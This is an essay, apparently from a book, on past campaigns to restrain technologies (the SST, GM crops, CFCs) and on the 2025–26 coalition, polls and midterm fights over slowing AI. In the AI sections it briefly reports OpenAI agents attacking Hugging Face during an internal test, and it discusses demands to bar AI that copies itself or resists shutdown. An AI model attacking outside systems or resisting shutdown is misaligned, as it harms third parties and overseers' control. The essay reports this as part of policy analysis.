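In March 1967 the physicist William Shurcliff and the biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Shurcliff worked at an electron accelerator in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had written the official account of the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. The league had nine members in its first months, according to the Harvard Crimson, and eventually about 4,000. Shurcliff ran it in the evenings and addressed its newsletters with a homemade machine. He sent newspapers accurate press releases and "bang zone" maps of the places that would hear the booms, and his handbook on the sonic boom sold more than 100,000 copies. He used only public information and had nothing to gain, so officials could not easily dismiss him as a disgruntled insider or a competitor.

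The government's own experts privately reached similar conclusions. In 1969 President Nixon asked a panel under the physicist Richard Garwin to review the programme, and it recommended ending government support. A separate committee's trade panel found that the foreign threat was not materialising, because Concorde's prospects were doubtful. Nixon kept Garwin's report secret and went ahead with the programme that September, saying he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport.

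Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, who had opposed the SST from the beginning, made some of this advice public. In April 1970 he wrote to the members of Nixon's review committee to ask whether they had changed their minds. All but one said their views were substantially the same. The exception was Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, who told a congressman, "I am a soldier." Russell Train, who chaired the White House's environmental council, then told Proxmire's committee that a fleet of 500 supersonic aircraft might damage the ozone layer. Garwin testified that one SST would make as much noise at the airport as fifty jumbo jets taking off together.

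Environmental groups formed the Coalition Against the SST in 1970. It recruited economists as far apart as Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith to oppose the project publicly. When the Department of Transportation sent each congressman a map of the contracts his state could expect, the coalition sent out another, by the economist George Eads, showing that nearly every state would pay more in taxes than it received. This helped with Olson's problem of costs spread thinly over millions of people, because a congressman could now tell voters how much their state stood to lose.

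### The votes in Congress

In 1967 only nineteen senators had voted against the money for the SST. By the 1970 election campaign it had become a national issue, and the majority disappeared:

| Vote | For the money | Against |
|---|---|---|
| House, May 1970 | 176 | 172 |
| Senate, December 1970 | 41 | 52 |
| House, March 1971 | 204 | 215 |
| Senate, March 1971 | 46 | 51 |

The SST was unusually easy to stop because it depended on a subsidy. Boeing would not build the aircraft with its own money, so supporters had to keep winning appropriations in both houses, and opponents could stop the programme by winning once. If it had needed five more years of funding, with one vote a year in each house, it would have had to survive ten votes. With a 90 per cent chance of winning each, and assuming the votes were independent, its chance of surviving all ten would have been about 35 per cent. Congress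 could also refuse the money without appointing inspectors or passing a new law on aircraft.

A budget vote also let people oppose the supersonic airliner for different reasons. Kurlander recounts that Senator Walter Mondale compared the $290 million proposed for the plane with $200 million a year for feeding hungry children. Senators could agree with that argument even if they didn't care about the plane's noise.

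### Protest or poor economics?

*The Great Boomdoggle*, a historian's paper on the campaign against the American supersonic airliner, credits the campaign's victory to the sonic boom. Primack and von Hippel say the boom and other environmental worries first drew attention to the project, but that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money. The economics had looked poor since 1963, and Congress had funded the project anyway, so poor economics cannot explain why Congress withdrew when it did. But protest alone would probably have failed against a profitable aircraft, since ordinary jets kept flying even though they disturbed people around airports.

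Concorde's record suggests that the United States lost little. It began carrying passengers in 1976, but only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, flew it regularly. A round trip cost $7,000 even with heavy subsidies, according to Reason's *Trump's FAA Moves To End the 50-Year Ban on Domestic Supersonic Flight* (2026). The Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. Boeing laid off thousands of SST workers during an already severe slump, and taxpayers had spent nearly a billion dollars on an aircraft that never flew. But Boeing also had the 747 and went on to sell more than 1,500 of them.

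Concorde is an imperfect test because the campaign also damaged its market. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over American land, which kept Concorde mostly on ocean routes. Even so, an aircraft that burned so much fuel would have struggled after oil prices rose that winter. The American campaigners let foreign rivals win a race that was not worth winning, as Nixon's advisers had given him good reason to suspect in 1969. Anyone who argues that a rival will build a technology anyway should also show what the rival would gain.

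### The ban on supersonic flight after fifty years

The FAA said in 1973 that it wanted to protect people from sonic booms and had no objection to speed itself. It banned supersonic flight over land because nobody could reliably control the booms or say what level was acceptable. On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban within 180 days. The FAA missed that deadline, but on 30 June 2026 it signed a proposal, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), to allow any flight whose boom stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot at the surface, far less than the 1.94 that Concorde's boom reached.

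The proposal relies partly on a technique in which the atmosphere bends the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground. Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, demonstrated this in early 2025 with a small test aircraft. A noise limit is better than a speed limit if airlines can reliably meet it, though Popular Science objects that nobody has yet tested how communities respond to the new aircraft. Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reports that the agency aimed to finish the proposed rule and another on take-off and landing noise by mid-2027.

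The economics remain doubtful. Rolls-Royce left Boom's engine project in 2022 and three other manufacturers were not interested, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026). Boom now hopes to help pay for its airliner by selling a version of the engine as a generator for AI data centres.

### How supermarkets turned against modified crops

Genetically modified crops carry genes that scientists have added or altered in a laboratory, often so that the plant survives a weedkiller or poisons insects. European shoppers were willing to buy them at first. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from modified tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and it sold well.

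Two events that year made shoppers more suspicious. In March the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of saying that beef was safe. In the autumn American soya arrived with modified and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers could no longer choose between them. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against the imports, and British newspapers took up the phrase "Frankenstein food".

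Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed genetically modified ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998. Larger chains and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé followed in 1999. The sociologist Rachel Schurman argues in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (2004) that the structure of the food industry gave campaigners this opening. A few large chains controlled most sales and competed for customers' trust.

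Modified ingredients saved the supermarkets very little. Suppose a chain makes a profit of 4 pence on each pound of sales, and avoiding modified ingredients would cut that by a tenth of a penny. It would earn more by avoiding them if keeping them would drive away more than 2.5 per cent of its shoppers. Shoppers are more likely to leave once a competitor advertises that it has dropped the ingredients. Competition makes it hard for an AI company to slow down, but it pushed one supermarket after another to give up modified ingredients.

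### The halt on approvals

The EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing the crops. These five governments held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council of Ministers, and 26 were enough to prevent the required majority. The European Commission could legally have approved crops when the governments failed to decide, but it chose not to.

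The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay, and that six countries had banned particular crops without proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe. By then the EU had introduced its labelling rules and, in May 2004, resumed approvals. Winning the case brought the complainants few customers, because trade law can require a government to decide on an application but cannot make people buy the food.

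European farmers still grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved before the halt, and nearly all of it is in Spain and Portugal. Since 2015 national governments have been able to ban cultivation without proving that a crop is dangerous, and most have. Yet Europe imports millions of tonnes of modified soya every year to feed its animals. Meat, milk and eggs from those animals need no label, so shoppers rarely think about the soya, and the restraint has lasted mainly where they can see the product.

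### The harm that restraint can do

The scientific evidence does not support the fear that modified food is unusually dangerous. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review by the US National Academies, found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) found that adopting them had on average raised yields by 22 per cent and reduced chemical pesticide use by 37 per cent. There are problems too, including weeds that have evolved resistance to weedkillers. Some opponents also object that a few companies own the seeds. Like Leo's complaint that a few people choose the values of AI, this objection would apply even if the technology were perfectly safe.

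Wealthy Europeans could easily do without modified food. The more serious charge against their campaign is that it hurt poorer people, and the best-known example is Golden Rice. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and colleagues announced that they had modified rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has long estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year, many of whom die. In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) calculated that the delay in introducing the rice had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life over a decade in India alone.

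That figure depends on when the rice would otherwise have been ready and how many people would have eaten it. Vitamin supplements and better diets can also reduce vitamin A deficiency. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover blame much of the delay on breeding problems. Early versions made too little beta-carotene, and some later ones yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew. The EU's halt had no legal force in Asia, so any effect on Golden Rice was indirect.

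But opponents clearly did delay the rice later. Protesters destroyed a Philippine field trial in 2013. The Philippines became the first country to approve commercial planting in 2021, but in April 2024 an appeals court revoked the permit after a petition by Greenpeace, a farmers' network and others. The court cited scientific uncertainty about safety. Nobody knows exactly how many children the opposition has harmed, but the number could be large, and the campaigners did not suffer the consequences of being wrong.

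A halt is less likely to do lasting harm if its supporters agree beforehand what evidence would end it. The biologists at Asilomar at least expected their precautions to change with the evidence. European governments named labelling rules as a condition for ending their halt, but many kept opposing cultivation after the EU adopted them.

Europe is reconsidering part of its position. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the old rules also cover crops made by gene editing, which can make small changes without adding foreign DNA. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments provisionally agreed to exempt many of these crops if breeders could have produced similar ones conventionally. The deal would still require labels on seed, but not on food. It excludes crops edited to tolerate weedkillers from the exemption. The Parliament's environment committee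 endorsed the deal in January 2026, before the final votes.

### Why AI is harder to stop this way

The expected profit from AI is much greater than it was from the SST or modified crops. Aircraft manufacturers could make only a marginal commercial case for the SST, and supermarkets could replace modified soya without losing sales. Investors have valued Anthropic at a trillion dollars or more because they expect its models to keep improving. A campaign against further progress threatens nearly all of that value.

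Ordinary people also see less of what they might object to in AI development. Sonic booms rattled the windows of people who had never bought an airline ticket, and labels let shoppers avoid genetically modified purée, but people don't notice a training run in their daily lives. Many also like the AI products they use, whereas shoppers lost almost nothing by giving up modified soya.

Finally, a frontier model can be dangerous without public funding and before it is imported or sold. Private investors pay for it, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. But AI depends on physical things that citizens and governments can obstruct, including data centres, which some local campaigners already oppose.

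Large customers such as banks, hospitals and government departments might be the closest equivalent to the supermarkets. They could refuse to buy from any developer that does not admit independent inspectors. If enough of them did, developers would compete to look careful, much as the supermarkets did. But this pressure could slow internal development only if the contracts covered the models a company keeps for itself as well as those it sells.

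## Unions, churches, campaigners and voters who oppose the AI race

The American supersonic airliner lost its funding after economists from the left and the right joined environmentalists in opposing it. A similarly mixed alliance has been forming against the AI race since late 2025. Trade unions, evangelical leaders, parents' groups, progressive Democrats and a former adviser to Donald Trump have signed demands for restraint. In November 2026, voters in about forty places restricted the data centres that AI runs on. But most of these allies have their own concerns, and slowing the race would not resolve all of them.

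### Three statements

The Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter, released the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The *Statement* calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry signed it. So did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. More than 100,000 other people later added their names, but the heads of the frontier developers did not.

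The statement is easier to support than the 2023 letter because it would not affect any product now on sale. It does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree, or how the public would consent.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed in March with a longer list of demands. Its first section, which the campaign site Stop the Race to Replace reprints, repeats the conditional ban on superintelligence. It also calls for an off switch on powerful systems and for independent review of highly autonomous ones before development begins. It would bar developers from designing AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.

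The rule on self-improvement would probably affect companies first. It is stricter than the waiting period Amodei proposes, because it would not expire. Much would depend on how "autonomously" is defined, since a company could try to avoid the rule by keeping one engineer nominally in charge.

The Declaration's website displays the logos of 42 organisations. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. The conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America also appear. About half of the 42 work mainly on AI or other digital technology, so the alliance is a little narrower than its most surprising members suggest. The religious endorsers are foundations and associations of leaders, and none is a large denomination.

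Members of the public who sign through Stop the Race to Replace agree to a milder pledge. They ask governments and companies to protect human dignity, work and relationships and to hold powerful AI companies accountable. The pledge, shown beside the form, does not mention superintelligence. The ban appears higher up the page, but campaigners can't safely assume that everyone who signs supports it.

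The third statement comes from online video creators who say their channels have more than 300 million subscribers combined. On Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, their single demand is to "slow down AI" through international agreements. They want governments to track AI chips and set up an inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. The Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The subscriber total counts people who follow several channels more than once, and some channels make videos for children, who cannot vote. But Mark Rober, who has 83 million subscribers, can reach people who would never read an open letter.

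### Different worries, one demand

The creators' reasons for signing show how varied the alliance is. One was alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, another wants to protect the environment, and a third is worried about misinformation.

Unions mostly want to protect jobs, and unlike the other partners, they can strike. SAG-AFTRA's members went on strike for 118 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract that requires studios to get an actor's consent before using a digital replica. The strike restrained film studios that use AI but did not slow the companies that build it, because few of those companies' engineers belong to a union. The American Federation of Teachers is in a more awkward position, because Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are funding the $23 million academy it announced in 2025 to train teachers in AI.

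Parents' groups worry about chatbots that befriend children. The Congress of Christian Leaders represents believers who fear that machines will replace human counsel and companionship. Its president is Johnnie Moore, the pastor who wrote to Trump in 2025. Privacy and democracy groups object to surveillance and to the power of a few companies. ControlAI, Pause AI and the Future of Life Institute worry most that humanity might not survive.

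The alliance's shared demand is that people must stay in control, which includes not building superintelligence until it is safe. The partners can easily agree on this because none of them would have to give anything up. The whole alliance would find it harder to support a ban on chatbots for teenagers or on replacing workers with AI, since some partners would gain much more than others.

### From a statement to a bill

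In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas put forward the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. After the midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for the same pause and ban. Common Dreams reports that she argued it "can't wait until 2027".

The bill goes further than the statements. The Declaration would allow superintelligence once scientists and the public agreed to it, whereas Common Dreams describes the bill's ban as permanent. The bill would also create a Cabinet-level agency. A conservative could therefore consistently endorse the Declaration and oppose the bill.

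Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, notes in Townhall that a majority in a September poll, including Trump voters, wanted an immediate halt to superintelligence development. He wants companies to stop racing towards recursive self-improvement, but he proposes a voluntary accord in which they would devote at least 75 per cent of their computing power to serving users. He likes this approach partly because it needs no new agency.

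Republican politicians who share the worry have tended to ask for less than Sanders does. In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory government tests of advanced models. Byron Donalds, who has just won the governorship of Florida, supported state AI regulations. Both positions depart from Trump's, but neither includes a general pause.

The alliance has found it easier to block a proposal than to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, after unions, child-safety groups and Republican governors had all objected. They could oppose the moratorium without agreeing on what the states should do instead, but a pause in AI development would require them to agree on which models it covers, who enforces it and when it ends.

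Supporters can fairly reply that every law involves such bargaining and that a shared principle gives them somewhere to start. But none of the three statements commits its signatories to keep supporting a bill once the details are disputed.

### What the polls asked

Polls differ widely on how much Americans support restraint, mainly because the pollsters asked different questions. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, but it is unusually helpful because it made voters choose between policies. Data for Progress, a progressive firm, asked only about the Sanders and Casar proposal. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll (2026) had the largest sample.

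| Poll in 2026 | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's? | Standards 66%, ban 21% |
| Same poll | Same sample | A temporary ban, or no regulation? | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| Data for Progress, September | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence? | Support 68%, oppose 25% |
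| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 64%, too slowly 8% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | Bad 57%, good 42% |

A pause has 68 per cent support when it is the only proposal on offer, while a ban on more powerful systems has 21 per cent when the alternative is mandatory standards. Many people will accept a halt if nothing else is available but would rather have AI that follows strict rules. Legislators who want a pause and those who vote for standards instead can therefore both truthfully claim majority support.

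Voters also oppose data centres less when they come with safeguards. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters about a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent wanted to ban it. Support for a ban fell to 38 per cent when the data centre came with safeguards.

The alliance's central demand has the broadest support. In the same poll, 82 per cent said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show it can be controlled. But people tend to agree with a statement when they hear no argument against it, so this figure probably overstates how many would still agree after hearing about the drawbacks.

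Opposition crosses party lines but is stronger among Democrats. In Labow's figures, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Data for Progress found that, among voters, 72 per cent of Democrats and 63 per cent of Republicans supported the pause and ban.

### How much voters care about AI

A person can favour a pause in AI development but vote on other issues, such as the price of petrol. In a July poll of 1,100 likely voters, 28 per cent named threats to democracy as their top issue, 27 per cent the economy, 16 per cent immigration and 13 per cent healthcare, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026). All other issues, including AI, shared the remaining 16 per cent.

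Voters gave data centres much more weight when asked about them directly. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23 per cent called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent a major factor. Questions like this inflate an issue's importance because people can call any number of issues crucial, while the July poll underestimates it because it allowed only one answer. AI was probably a strong secondary issue for many voters and the main issue for few.

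Political analysts Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued in a conversation for The Argument that AI's dangers remain theoretical to people who don't see the effects in their own lives, but that opinion can shift quickly once they do. Yank-Jacobs worried that such a shift would take a crisis.

Labow reports that 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party on AI, while 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more.

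### Money in the midterm elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the midterms. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter regulation and has received money from Dario Amodei. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which was published before two of the races were called.

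| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary, June | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Alex Bores |

Win rates are weak evidence of which network changed more votes. Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of their races and Public First's won 59 per cent, but Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

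The fight over Bores had the clearest consequences. Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress, a defeat that could have frightened other legislators away from regulating AI. But OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes AI regulation. That sum was nearly half of what its network spent on the elections.

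Campaign spending did not reliably win agreement or elections either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Donalds, who then endorsed the kind of state rules its donors oppose. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost, although Trump had carried the state by 18 points.

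Supporters of regulation also gained two experienced colleagues in the House. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who will represent districts in Colorado and California, designed two of the most far-reaching state AI laws.

### Did AI decide the election?

Anger over data centres helped the Democrats win control of Congress, according to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). Democrats who took tough positions on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after attacking his late change of mind on data centres.

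But Democrats were winning almost everywhere, including in races where AI hardly came up. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the election was a referendum on Trump and the economy, and that calling it an AI election was "just wish-casting".

The best evidence against him is a survey reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. In August, researchers asked 1,000 adults about data centres and how they planned to vote. Among people who opposed a local data centre, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

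This does not prove that data centres changed votes. Trump had championed them, so some people may have turned against data centres because they already disliked him. A quarter of those who opposed data centres planned to vote Republican anyway. A better test would compare similar districts with and without a proposed data centre. AI probably helped Democrats in a few close races, but the results cannot show how many.

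Democrats have promised to act on the result. Casar wants the new House majority to make AI a top priority, and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts has promised to send technology executives many subpoenas. Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature, but a pause would have to survive a possible filibuster, which takes 60 Senate votes to end, and Trump's veto.

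### Data centres as a lever

Ballot measures are much clearer evidence of voters' views than elections between candidates, because voters decide only one question. Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters restricted data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, 21 of which were in Ohio. NDTV Profit gives a slightly different count of 43 cities. The measures ranged from California to North Dakota, so opposition was not confined to Democratic states.

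Unlike the three statements, these votes have legal effect. A town can refuse a building permit without understanding AI, just as the Cambridge city council halted some recombinant DNA experiments without first settling the science. Checking whether a company is building a data centre also doesn't require access to its computers.

But most measures restrict only new construction in one place. One imposed a 180-day moratorium in Maine, and another prohibited a type of battery storage in Kansas. Existing data centres can keep running, and a company that fails to get permission in Ohio can try Indiana or the Persian Gulf.

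Texas could matter more because so much construction is planned there. In August 2026 Abbott announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres, although a year earlier he had wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development". The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some permits, and officials shut down the automatic system that issued them. Hinojosa said Abbott's pause was "in name only" and has promised a real moratorium, but she does not take office until January.

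RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* notes that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to stop construction and expansion nationwide through an AI Data Center Moratorium Act. A national freeze would be much harder to avoid. Thayer cites an estimate that frontier developers use less than 40 per cent of their computing power to serve users. Suppose a company uses 60 of its 100 units of computing power to develop AI and the other 40 to serve customers, and planned to grow to 150 units with the same split, which would have given it 90 for development. If a freeze kept it at 100 units, it could reach 90 for development only by cutting the customers' share from 40 to 10 and giving up most of its income.

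Even so, a freeze would not stop progress. At the slowest rate of algorithmic improvement that Barnett cites, the same 60 units would do three times as much work after a year. A freeze would also apply equally to a data centre for hospital software and one for training a frontier model. A government that cared only about dangerous AI would do better to regulate how companies use the chips.

Many opponents of data centres aren't trying to slow AI. In a survey reported in Talking Points Memo, 28 per cent of opponents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of utilities. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Companies could win over some of the others with quieter cooling, recycled water and their own power stations. In March, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others pledged to build their own energy infrastructure so that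 households would not pay for it.

This is a serious weakness for campaigners who hope to turn local anger into a pause on superintelligence. Their best reply is that a delay is useful whatever the neighbours' motives, because it gives legislators time and makes companies more willing to negotiate.

### Who pays for the campaigns

Critics complain that a few rich donors fund much of the alliance. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. Sledge reports that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, and that Anthropic, which is itself in the race, gave millions of dollars to an associated non-profit that campaigns for regulation, on condition that none of the money went to elections.

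Campaigners can point out that their opponents have more money. Miller and colleagues report that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, while Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million in Texas alone. Donors also did not create the opposition to data centres. In the NBC exit poll, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new one in their community.

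The Anthropic money is still a problem because it lets critics dismiss independent campaigners as a competitor's lobbyists. This complaint applies less to unions, whose members' dues pay for most of their work. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that the labour-backed super PAC Guardrails Alliance, launched in June, spent more than $1 million opposing two congressional candidates, both of whom lost.

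### Present harms and everyday use

Some critics on the left think that warnings about extinction distract people from what AI is already doing. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, says that superintelligence is not coming and that the danger is "the technofascists" who control the software. If she is right, a ban on superintelligence would not affect mass surveillance or the monitoring of workers.

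Some evidence suggests that worrying about an AI catastrophe does not make people worry less about AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in Britain and the United States. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Legislators' time is limited, however, and a Congress that spent a year on superintelligence might never get to chatbots for children. The Declaration is meant to avoid this problem by opposing both superintelligence and the concentration of power in a few companies.

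Americans also keep using the products they distrust. In the October poll, half of adults said AI was good for them personally, although 57 per cent thought it was bad for society and 33 per cent saw a high risk that it would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that earlier that month 46 per cent of the public viewed AI favourably and 45 per cent unfavourably, and that an even larger share used it every week.

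People's continued use of chatbots is poor evidence that they are content with the speed of AI development. One person who gives up a chatbot loses something useful and has no noticeable effect on the race, which is Olson's problem again. Drivers can want stricter safety rules for cars without giving up driving. Widespread use does make a mass boycott unlikely, though, and a pause that took away the tools people already use would quickly lose support. The conditional ban on superintelligence avoids that risk because it would leave today's chatbots on sale.

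## The agreement to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals

Few people are likely to give up chatbots to slow the AI race, but in the mid-1970s many Americans stopped buying certain spray cans because scientists thought the gas inside might damage the atmosphere. The gas was a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), and manufacturers also used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The agreement has restrained a worldwide industry for almost forty years.

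### A theory about spray cans

CFCs were popular because they were cheap and not poisonous. They were also so stable that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air by the early 1970s. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would happen to them and published their work in *Nature* in June 1974.

CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) then reacts with ozone (O₃), a form of oxygen with three atoms:

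Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can react with another ozone molecule, so one atom can destroy about 100,000 of them. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer would cause more skin cancer, eye disease and crop damage.

Rowland and Molina called for an end to CFCs in aerosols. The industry replied that nobody had observed CFCs destroying ozone in the stratosphere. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that DuPont, the world's largest producer, and other chemical companies put $3–5 million into research and asked for a delay of two or three years. DuPont warned that businesses connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Its chairman promised in advertisements that the company would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a danger to health.

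DuPont later explained that the theory predicted only gradual damage, so there seemed to be time for more research. This argument was weak because the harm would continue after production stopped. CFCs last for decades, so chlorine from each year's sales would still be reaching the stratosphere long after the research was finished.

Shoppers began giving up aerosol sprays before governments banned CFCs in them. Pumps and roll-on sticks worked nearly as well, so aerosols were easy to give up. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other consumer brands followed. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and in 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned all but essential ones. American consumption of CFCs fell by half and DuPont lost a third of its CFC business, according to Smith's (1998) study of the ethics of the company's strategy.

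Most European governments did not adopt a similar ban, and their companies kept selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost 20 per cent of the world market because of the ban. By the mid-1980s, growth in the use of CFCs in refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam had outweighed the reduction from the ban. The boycott and the ban had held back total CFC use for about a decade.

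### The hole over Antarctica

In the early 1980s the danger seemed to be receding. The US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss from 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate on research but did not require them to cut ozone-destroying chemicals.

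Two months later three British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had been falling steeply every spring. No model had predicted such a rapid loss. Scientists disagreed about whether CFCs or natural causes were to blame, but the ozone "hole" alarmed the public far more than forecasts of ozone loss had.

Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian microbiologist who headed the UN Environment Programme, pushed governments to negotiate and often met the heads of the main delegations privately. Richard Benedick, a career diplomat, led the American side. He wanted a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent, while the European Community, home to DuPont's main competitors, preferred a cap on production. Benedick also faced opposition in Washington. Newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, would rather have people wear hats and sunglasses than restrict the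 chemicals.

An economic study helped Benedick win the argument at home. As he recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), the president's Council of Economic Advisers compared the cost of controls with the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits far exceeded the cost, whether the council used the EPA's cost estimate or the industry's.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, contrasts the United States' ready acceptance of the Montreal Protocol with its rejection of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. He thinks much of the difference lies in what each treaty offered Americans. Sunstein notes that for the United States and some other countries, action on ozone was worthwhile even if they acted alone. Suppose, for example, that controls cost the United States 1 unit, that American cuts alone spare Americans 5 units of harm, and that worldwide cuts spare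 them 12. The country then gains 4 by acting alone and 11 if everyone joins. Restraint benefits it whatever others do, so it is not in a prisoner's dilemma, but it still has a good reason to want a treaty.

Daniel Magraw, who responded to Sunstein's article, doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable. Estimates like these do depend heavily on the value an economist gives to a life saved many decades from now. But the analysis mattered politically because it came from the White House's own economists, not from environmentalists.

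### How the treaty works

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required richer countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level, and to 50 per cent before the end of the century.

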